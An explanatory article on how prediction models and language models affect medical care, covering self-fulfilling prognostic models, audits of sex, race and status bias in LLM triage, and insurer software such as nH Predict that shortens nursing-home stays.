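The US transplant network barred formulas with a race term in 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to identify the Black patients on their lists whom the old formula had held back and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. By early 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit. The credit moves a patient up the list, but it came too late for those who had already died or become too ill for surgery.

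Clinic scheduling became fairer when the software took account of race, but these two formulas needed race removed. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, five studies included protected attributes such as race in the model to reduce bias, and four excluded them. The choice depends on how the model uses the attribute. The scheduling software uses race to identify which patients overbooking disadvantages, so that it can adjust the schedule. The birth calculator used race to lower a woman's estimated chances because of how other women in her group had fared.

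### Predictions that make themselves come true

If the birth calculator leads a woman to have a caesarean, nobody finds out whether a vaginal birth would have succeeded. In other cases, doctors give less treatment to patients who are predicted to do badly, and when those patients do badly, the model looks accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically how using an accurate model can harm patients. Its main example is radiotherapy that eases symptoms in the last stage of cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it reserves radiotherapy for those who will live longest according to a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, but patients who have them die sooner, so the hospital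 stops treating the patients who would benefit.

With invented numbers, the result could look like this.

| Tumour | Patients | Alive after six months if all are treated | Alive after six months if only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After the hospital in the table starts using the model, 20 more patients die, which raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 and makes the model appear to have improved.

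Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, but now use a model to divide patients into two groups and treat only the group with the better predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both groups, the group that loses it is worse off, yet the model's AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the model performed well or badly on the old records, so good results on those records don't rule out this harm.

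Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose nobody used to receive a certain heart drug, and doctors now give it to patients the model rates as being at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

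Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if its use doesn't affect outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changes or because it changes only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20% did. A calibration check would reveal this mismatch but not its cause.

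The usual response to such a mismatch is to update the model, which could make matters worse. The updated model would predict 20% survival, doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% of patients would survive. The model would then pass both checks while the harm continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI in the United States and Europe focus too much on predictive performance to catch this kind of harm.

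Ranking patients by predicted outcome can entrench unequal treatment. If a group has received poor care in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for its members. If doctors then reserve a scarce treatment for patients with good predicted outcomes, the group gets less of it, and the next set of records will again show poor outcomes.

The study proves that this kind of harm can occur even when a model has a good AUC. Its proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, whereas in practice doctors treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. In simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC under fairly ordinary treatment effects, so the problem does not require extreme conditions. The study used no patient data, so neither the proofs nor the simulations show how common the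 harm is in hospitals.

Some doctors do use predictions as the theory describes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor predicted outcome from treatment that would probably be futile. Using the score harms these patients if the treatment would have helped them, and the score's accuracy can't establish whether it would. In Britain the immediate danger may be limited. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, told The Independent that such models "are not that widely used at the moment in the NHS" (*AI health warning as researchers say algorithms could discriminate against patients*).

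The best way to find out is to give the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compare how their patients fare. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier but less reliable, for the same reason as in the intensive care unit that switched to admitting by priority.

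## How safely and evenly do current AI systems triage patients?

### How nurses sort patients

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. A nurse gives level 1 to a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 to one who is at high risk, confused, or in severe pain or distress. Stable patients get level 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether the nurse expects them to need at least two resources (such as blood tests and a scan), one, or none. The lower levels therefore measure workload as well as urgency. A stable patient who needs blood tests and a scan ranks above one who needs only a scan, even if both are in equal danger.

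The boundary between ESI levels 2 and 3 matters most in practice. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used records of 407,428 visits to a Boston emergency department, and 87% of those patients were at one of these two levels. The ESI handbook leaves part of the choice between the two levels to the nurse's overall impression of the patient, and a nurse can see how hard someone is breathing and whether they can walk.

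Sax and colleagues estimate that staff mistriage about a third of patients, so there is plenty of room for software to improve on them. The estimate doesn't show whether mistakes are more common for some groups of patients than others. In hospital records, Black and Hispanic patients get less urgent scores than White patients with the same complaint, but the groups may differ in how ill they are when they arrive.

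*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities by Race* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers filmed four triage cases three times each, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed nurses one randomly chosen version of each case. The 191 nurses underestimated the urgency of 24% of the Hispanic patients, 22% of the Black patients and 18% of the White patients. These differences could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for the case, the nurse, the department and the actor's sex, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic as for White patients, with a confidence interval from 1.002 to 2.82, which only just excludes no difference. Each case also had one actor per group, so differences in how convincingly the actors showed pain could explain some of the gap.

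Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, looked for bias in nurses' scores by training a language model to copy the triage scores that staff at Bordeaux University Hospital had recorded. They then gave the model about 72,000 other records from the hospital in two versions that differed only in the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent score. In the American MIMIC-IV records, the difference was 2.2 points.

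If the model has learned the nurses' habits, the nurses slightly under-rate the urgency of women's cases. The average difference in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of a triage level, too small to matter for any one patient. It also depended on how the researchers swapped the patient's sex. Changing only the sex field in the record moved scores towards less urgent, while changing only the wording of the notes moved them towards more urgent, whatever the patient's original sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues see the result as a reason to look more closely at what nurses do, which seems right.

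The Bordeaux model also provides a benchmark for the models below. Researchers measure agreement on triage with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises big disagreements more than small ones. In published studies, human experts agreed with each other at 0.61 to 0.81. The Bordeaux model agreed with the recorded scores at 0.72.

### Missed emergencies

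In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions and soon had millions of users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 clinician-written cases from 21 areas of medicine. They put each case to the tool under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and barriers to care, and collected 960 answers. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they judged the answers against a consensus of physicians who used guidelines from 56 medical societies.

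The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies correctly, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). But it recommended getting checked within 24 to 48 hours to patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and to patients whose breathing was about to fail.

The tool also did badly on non-urgent cases. These belong at the bottom of the scale, so the errors must have been over-triage. It was therefore rating the least urgent cases too high and the most urgent too low. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought this probably reflected the mix of cases in the training data.

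When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds that the recommendation would change were also 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, that increase in the odds would raise the share to about 38%. The effect is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

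The most worrying result concerns the crisis message that ChatGPT Health is supposed to show when a user may be suicidal. The message appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when they described one, even though a specific method usually signals more immediate danger. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". People who know that the tool can show a crisis message may think their situation is less serious when it doesn't appear.

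Other chatbots also have trouble with crises. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three and found that ChatGPT gave a complete response to a crisis in 12 of 30 answers, Google's Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Across all the cases in the test, they under-triaged 10%, 16% and 22% respectively.

OpenAI welcomed the study of ChatGPT Health but objected to its method. According to Digital Health Insights, a spokesperson said that the tool is meant for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, and that a single prompt is not a fair test. The researchers replied that their cases were already clear and complete, and that real patients, who leave things out and contradict themselves, are unlikely to get better advice.

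The reply deals with only part of the objection. Follow-up questions can't give the tool information it already has, but they might change how it interprets that information. A longer conversation also gives the user more chances to play down the symptoms, which tended to make the advice worse. Running the same 60 cases as conversations, with actors or software answering the tool's questions, would show whether follow-up questions improve the advice.

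The 52% can't be read as the rate at which the tool misses emergencies among its actual users, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include. Each case also appears 16 times, so a few emergencies that the tool got wrong under every condition could raise the figure a lot. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* used a different selection of five emergencies. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to the emergency department, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye. Most of the five were well-known emergencies, including stroke, sepsis and a blood clot in the lung. ChatGPT Health got that kind right too, so the two results are compatible. Five cases are, however, far too few to show that a tool is safe.

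*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies of tools that patients and clinics have used, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17%. The studies define under-triage differently, and the one with the lowest rate may have used a stricter definition. None reported a serious adverse event attributed to the AI, but this is only partly reassuring because the studies were small. Even if a study follows 581 patients and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 200.

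The models that Young and Matthews audited also put fewer patients at level 1, the most urgent level, than nurses did. Nurses put 16.8% of the sampled patients there. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, whose ratings matched the nurses' most closely overall, put only 1.6% there and gave level 2 to most of the other patients the nurses had rated level 1. Patients at level 2 are still seen quickly, so this error is less dangerous than telling someone with ketoacidosis to wait a day or two.

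### Why a good diagnosis is not enough

A model can be good at diagnosis and still be bad at triage. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same chest pain, and 15 are having a heart attack while 85 have strained a muscle. A model that always picks the most likely diagnosis will diagnose all 100 with a strained muscle and be right for 85% of them. If it sets priority according to its diagnosis, it will send all 15 patients with heart attacks to the back of the queue.

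Triage also has to account for the less likely diagnosis. Each of these patients has a 15% chance of a heart attack, well above the 9% threshold from the earlier example, so staff should treat all 100 as possible emergencies. Conversely, a model that mistakes a clot in the lung for severe pneumonia may still give the patient the right priority.

Becker's reports that ChatGPT Health often reassured users even when it had identified dangerous symptoms, so at least some of its errors came after that point. Its advice alone can't show whether it assigned a low probability to an emergency or set too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. Yamin and colleagues' method, which elicits the probability and the recommendation separately, could help distinguish these explanations.

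Unlike a diagnosis, a patient's correct place in the queue also depends on who else is waiting, so it may change when more patients arrive.

### Changing only the patient's sex

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care on ChatGPT Health's advice, but they could not rule out differences large enough to matter. Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases. The usual method is a counterfactual audit, which changes one attribute of a patient, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. Each patient is compared with themselves, so differences in how ill men and women are when they arrive can't explain the result.

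Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from the Boston records. The two cases in each pair share the patient's real age, vital signs, complaint and medication, and differ only in sex, pronouns and an invented first name. The researchers asked five language models for an ESI level under four prompts and collected 374,275 answers. The table shows the results for the plain prompt and for one that left out the patient's name, age and sex.

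| Model | Pairs with different levels | Times the woman ranked lower for each time the man did | Pairs with different levels, identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the woman and the man were given different triage levels, but it doesn't show which of them was worse off. Out of 100 pairs, DeepSeek changed its answer for 12, and the woman was worse off in about eight of them and the man in about four. Nemotron changed its answer for 44, with the woman worse off in 21 and the man in 23. DeepSeek therefore disadvantages women more often than men, even though it is much more consistent than Nemotron.

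Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to the patient's sex by more than random variation would explain, but the last column casts doubt on that. Once the name, sex and pronouns are removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so a consistent model would give both the same answer. Gemini's answers almost always matched. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron gave different answers to the two versions about as often as before, or more often, so many of their original flips may also have been noise. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and the answer changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs. One column can't simply be subtracted from the other, because leaving out a patient's age may itself make a model less consistent.

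The direction of the flips is much better evidence of bias. Random noise should lower men's and women's rankings equally often, but DeepSeek ranked the woman lower 2.15 times as often as the man. That ratio fell to exactly 1.00 when the identifying details were removed. The skew was also strongest in chest pain cases, where it could do the most harm. In those cases, DeepSeek ranked the woman lower 91 times and the man lower 10 times, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one.

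Gemini's skew grew with age, from a ratio of 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. In heart attack care, younger women do worst compared with men of the same age, so an audit that looked only for this known human pattern would have missed Gemini's.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this bias either, because the two models with the strongest bias against women, DeepSeek and Gemini, agreed best with the nurses. DeepSeek also met one formal test of fairness, since women and men it put at the same level were about equally likely to be admitted to hospital.

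### What changing the prompt did

Young and Matthews tried three remedies. One removed the patient's identity. Another prompted the model to judge only by clinical severity and ignore demographics. The third prompted it to reason step by step about the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need. This table shows each model's agreement with the nurses, in weighted kappa.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fairness instruction | Identity removed | Step by step |
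|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.366 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.208 | −0.017 |

With the plain prompt, even the best model falls just short of the range for human experts, though that range comes from studies of different patients.

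Telling the model to be fair worked for Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The instruction backfired for two other models, raising the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that it drew the models' attention to the details they were supposed to ignore. It may also just have made their answers less consistent, which running the same cases twice would show.

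Removing patients' identities ended DeepSeek's bias but somewhat reduced its agreement with the nurses. Part of that drop probably comes from losing the patient's age, which matters clinically because the same chest pain is more alarming at 70 than at 20. When Young and Matthews removed the name and sex but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25. A hospital using DeepSeek would therefore have to accept either a little bias or slightly less clinical information.

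Step-by-step reasoning worsened the results most. Agreement fell for all five models, and the flip rate rose to between 47% and 64% for all but Gemini. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because it stopped distinguishing between patients and put 93% of them at level 1. Young and Matthews think that a model made to list risk factors rates the patient as more urgent with each one it lists.

That explanation may be right, but level 1 for nearly everybody is odd enough to warrant checking for an extraction error. The researchers' software had to find the level in a much longer answer, and it could have picked up a number from the list of steps instead. Reading a few dozen of the raw answers would show whether it did. None of the five models was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, so the result may not apply to those.

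### One extra line about a child

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, audited ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They used 352 records from a children's emergency department and added one line to each about a detail such as the family's insurance, housing or need for an interpreter. In the prompt, they instructed the models to ignore such details.

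The researchers first ran each case five times unchanged. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer all five times for fewer than 4% of the children. The others were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, so random variation between runs can't explain the results that follow.

Neither size nor medical training made a model reliable. A line about race or language changed the answer of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's large open model, in 53% of cases. A version of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, had the worst result. It changed its answer in 72% of cases and moved the child by more than one triage level in 55%.

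Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was the steadiest after further training on triage cases scored by nurses. It changed its answer in under 5% of cases, compared with 19% before the training. It still raised the urgency every time the extra line described the child as having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore whatever came last.

This is the most promising remedy in any of the audits, but the model may have learned the nurses' biases along with their skill. Aljohani and colleagues also confirmed the result on 245 outside cases written in the style of the ESI handbook. However, the training data included 245 handbook-style cases too, and if they are the same ones, the outside test is weak evidence of how the model handles new patients.

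All these figures compare a case that has an extra line with the same case without one. For the untrained Qwen model, even a line saying that the family spoke English changed 19% of the answers, so some of the effect is a reaction to any added text. Comparing that line with one saying that the family needed an interpreter is more informative. The English line moved 14% of children to a less urgent level and 5% to a more urgent one. The interpreter line moved 9% to a less urgent level and 17% to a more urgent one, so the model favoured children whose families did not speak English.

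Two of the added lines described the department rather than the child. A system that gives hidden weight to throughput might rate children as less urgent when the department is busy. The retrained model lowered its urgency rating in 10.5% of cases when the line mentioned a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% when it mentioned a weekday. But it did so less often for a line about overcrowding (6%) than for one about a quiet period (10%). The model is reacting to things it should ignore, but it shows no consistent tendency to ration care when the department is full.

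### Choosing between two equal patients

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made a model choose between two patients, whereas an ESI level describes one patient at a time. On 8 October 2025, they gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 pairs of invented patients competing for one resource, such as a quick specialist appointment, a place on a home monitoring programme or a grant from a hospital foundation. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patients differed in age, sex, race, appearance, job, fame, donations to the hospital and friends in its management.

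Gandhi and Balas used the choices to predict how often a patient with each attribute would be chosen over one who differed only in that attribute. An Indigenous patient would be chosen over a White one 80.7% of the time, and a Black patient 66.3% of the time. A banker, surgeon or other high-status worker would be chosen over a service worker only 30.5% of the time. Major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders would be chosen about as rarely. Human hospital staff tend to treat high-status and well-connected patients better than others.

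The model did not consistently apply the principle that the worst-off come first, which some people would use to defend a preference for disadvantaged patients. It was slightly less likely to choose an unemployed patient than a service worker, and it would choose a 90-year-old over a 60-year-old only 41% of the time, even though, according to the prompt, both would benefit equally.

The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100. Being Indigenous instead of White added about 17 points on average, and having a high-status job instead of service work subtracted about 17. By those figures, an Indigenous banker and a White shop worker would score about the same. This implies a trade-off between race and occupation that nobody wrote down and no hospital approved. The estimate is only approximate because Gandhi and Balas did not test whether an attribute counts for more in some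 combinations than in others.

The study can't show how much weight the systems give race or status relative to medical need, because need never varied. Suppose urgency runs from 0 to 1, and one system adds 0.01 to an Indigenous patient's score while another adds 0.5. Both would pick the Indigenous patient when two patients are equally urgent. The first would switch if the other patient were slightly sicker, but the second would pick an Indigenous patient with an urgency of 0.45 over another patient with 0.9. This audit would give identical results for both systems, even though the first has a harmless way of breaking ties and the second is dangerous. The 17-point gaps suggest more than a tie-break, but nobody knows how many points a more urgent illness would have added.

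The set-up probably also exaggerated the effects. The model had to pick one patient and could not say that the two were equal, suggest a lottery or ask a clinician. With no medical reason to prefer either patient, it could be swayed by any other detail, including the order in which they appeared. It chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. Gandhi and Balas corrected for this by averaging over both orders, but a hospital using such a model might not, and a patient's chances could then depend on their place in the list.

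These audits disagree on whom AI systems favour. DeepSeek ranked women lower than men with the same symptoms, while the GPT-5 model favoured women, choosing them 56.8% of the time. The audits also tested very different tasks, including rating the urgency of chest pain and awarding a grant. A finding about one model on one task is therefore poor evidence about other models or tasks, and may not hold for the same model after an update.

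The audits also share two gaps. The models were given only text, while a triage nurse can see that someone is grey and struggling to breathe. Nobody was treated, so the audits can measure how often an answer changed but not how many patients would have been harmed. To measure the weight that matters most, researchers would need to make one of the two patients gradually sicker and record when the model changes its choice.

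## What happens when software sets how much care a person gets?

Triage software ranks patients, while software in long-term care usually sets an amount, such as hours of help a week, days in a nursing home or a yearly budget. Errors in the amount cause harm slowly. Someone who needs 30 hours of help a week but gets 20 may be fine for a month, then fall or develop an infected pressure sore. It is hard to prove that the missing hours were the cause, because frail people also fall and get sores when they have enough help.

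When software sets a person's care too low, months can pass before anybody questions the amount. A nurse may see a patient get worse in a waiting room, but many people in long-term care live alone or have dementia, and some cannot read a decision letter or appeal against it.

### A forecast of when a patient will leave

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per person. The less care an insurer pays for, the more of that payment it keeps. Stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after hospital with daily nursing or therapy, are a large expense. A plan has to cover a stay only while the patient needs that level of care, so somebody has to decide when the need ends.

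naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will get and how far they will recover. It also estimates the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need after leaving, and it reports where similar patients went next.

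Suppose five similar patients needed 8, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days of care. The average, 16.6 days, is a sensible figure for planning. If an insurer used it as a limit, two of the five would have to leave too soon, one of them more than 11 days early, even if the forecast were exactly right on average.

The figure of 16.6 days comes from the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, described her case in a March 2023 article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, after concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone.

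STAT also reported, in its summary of the series for the Online Journalism Awards (*Denied by AI*), that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target allows some patients to stay longer, but only if others leave early. In the example above, the slowest patient's extra 11 days would have to come out of the other four patients' stays.

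A target like this also makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. If staff end patients' stays near the predicted day, the records will show that patients left when predicted. The survival model in the radiotherapy example was self-confirming in much the same way.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, called the tool "a guide" for providers and families, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth says in its court filing that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says that only the company's doctors, who number about 122, can refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

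Even if all of that is true, the estimate can still affect how long people stay. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, although the final choice of date is theirs. Because a stay continues until somebody questions it, two patients who are recovering equally slowly could have their stays questioned on day 16 and day 25 because their estimates differ, even if the doctor who decides never sees either estimate.

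### What the Senate inquiry found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. Most of its figures concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care before the patient gets it. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused.

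| Requests from Medicare Advantage patients | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall refusal rate hardly moved because requests for care after a hospital stay are a small part of the total. A regulator who saw only that rate, the one insurers had to publish, would have missed a ninefold rise in refusals for skilled nursing.

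The rise coincided with naviHealth's takeover of this work, and 2022 was its first full year in charge, so its management is a plausible cause. The rise is weaker evidence against nH Predict, because the figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cuts stays short. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict in either setting, so naviHealth's refusal rates can evidently be high without the algorithm.

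Whether nH Predict affected admissions is also in dispute. The subcommittee obtained a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that if this meant the algorithm decided admissions, the document was wrong. In its later court filing, the company says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies they used it for some part before then.

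Another UnitedHealthcare model shows more clearly how an insurer's operational objectives can get into the software. It sorted requested procedures into those to approve automatically and those for staff to review. The "weights" that the subcommittee lists include how often the company already refused the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money that automatic approval would save on staff. Using past refusals could also reinforce them, since a service that was often refused would get more scrutiny, which can lead to more refusals.

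In early tests, reviews took less time and refusals went up. The company said refusals rose because the model found evidence against approval that the first reviewers had missed. That may be true, but a fair test would also count the evidence for approval that reviewers had missed. If a tool finds only missed evidence against approval, correcting those mistakes can only raise the refusal rate.

At CVS, the preference was more explicit. The company tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought it should refuse. Internal documents called these "mistake" approvals. An insurer loses money when it approves a request it should have refused, but it loses little by wrongly refusing one unless the patient appeals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals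 patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The subcommittee's documents show that the company explored the idea, but not that it used such a tool.

The staff concluded that insurers were replacing judgements of medical need with calculations of financial gain. They did not isolate the effect of any algorithm, but they fairly added that the data were troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

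### What a 90% reversal rate means

The most repeated claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, is an allegation from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the families of two patients filed against UnitedHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* explains that the figure is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

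If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, or the rest may have had equally strong cases but been too ill to appeal. High reversal rates are not unique to nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, more than 80% of appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals of all kinds succeeded in 2023.

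The inspector general of the US health department published better figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed against 18% of the refusals, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, and 97% of appeals against its refusals succeeded.

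Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes about 180 appeals and 171 reversals, so insurers eventually reversed at least 17% of all refusals. This finding is much firmer than the 90% claim, but it concerns admission, not length of stay, and does not separate decisions that involved an algorithm from those that did not.

Some of the reversed refusals may have been correct when they were made. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. A reviewer could rightly refuse an incomplete request and then approve it once the missing record arrived. The investigators said they could not tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate.

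Paperwork is a less convincing explanation for the reversals at UnitedHealth, which overturned 99.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. Either nearly everyone who appealed had a good case, or the company gives way to almost anyone who appeals. Either way, patients who don't appeal go without care that an appeal would have got them. They are likely to include the sickest patients and those with nobody to help them.

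Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have asked for data that would bear more directly on nH Predict. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes letters to the three big insurers. The published letter sets a deadline of 28 July 2026. The senators asked how many nursing-home patients received notice that coverage would end, how long they had stayed by then, and how many won an appeal and then received another notice. If investigators could match the notice dates to nH Predict's forecasts, they could see whether notices cluster around the predicted day even when patients recover at different speeds.

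### The case against UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The families therefore have to show that the company broke this promise, and showing that the forecasts were inaccurate is neither necessary nor sufficient.

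The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) gave the families much of what they had asked for. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also disclose the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth and name the members of its internal AI review board. But it can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines on which nH Predict is based, because the court was not persuaded that these matter to a contract claim. The case may therefore show who made the decisions but not how the software weighs a patient's needs.

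The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no class action has yet gone to trial on that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting their bid to sue on behalf of all affected members. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence against the families' claim for overpaid premiums. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. Under the court's 2025 timetable, work with trial experts was to run until April 2027, so a verdict is unlikely before then.

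### Hours of help at home

A case from Arkansas went further and exposed errors in the software. The state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled and older people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set their hours of care by judgement. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still asked a long list of questions, but the software used some of the answers to sort people into groups, which determined their hours.

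Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. Sorting people into groups can turn small differences into cuts of this size. Suppose people who need help with four daily tasks get 32 hours a week and people who need help with three get 20. Someone in the first group loses 12 hours a week if a nurse records that they can manage one of the four tasks alone.

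The litigation revealed that the software did not count cerebral palsy correctly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, and that it left out problems related to diabetes. Correcting these programming mistakes did not require deciding how much care people deserve. But the people affected could not have found the mistakes, because nobody had shown them how the software calculated their hours from their answers.

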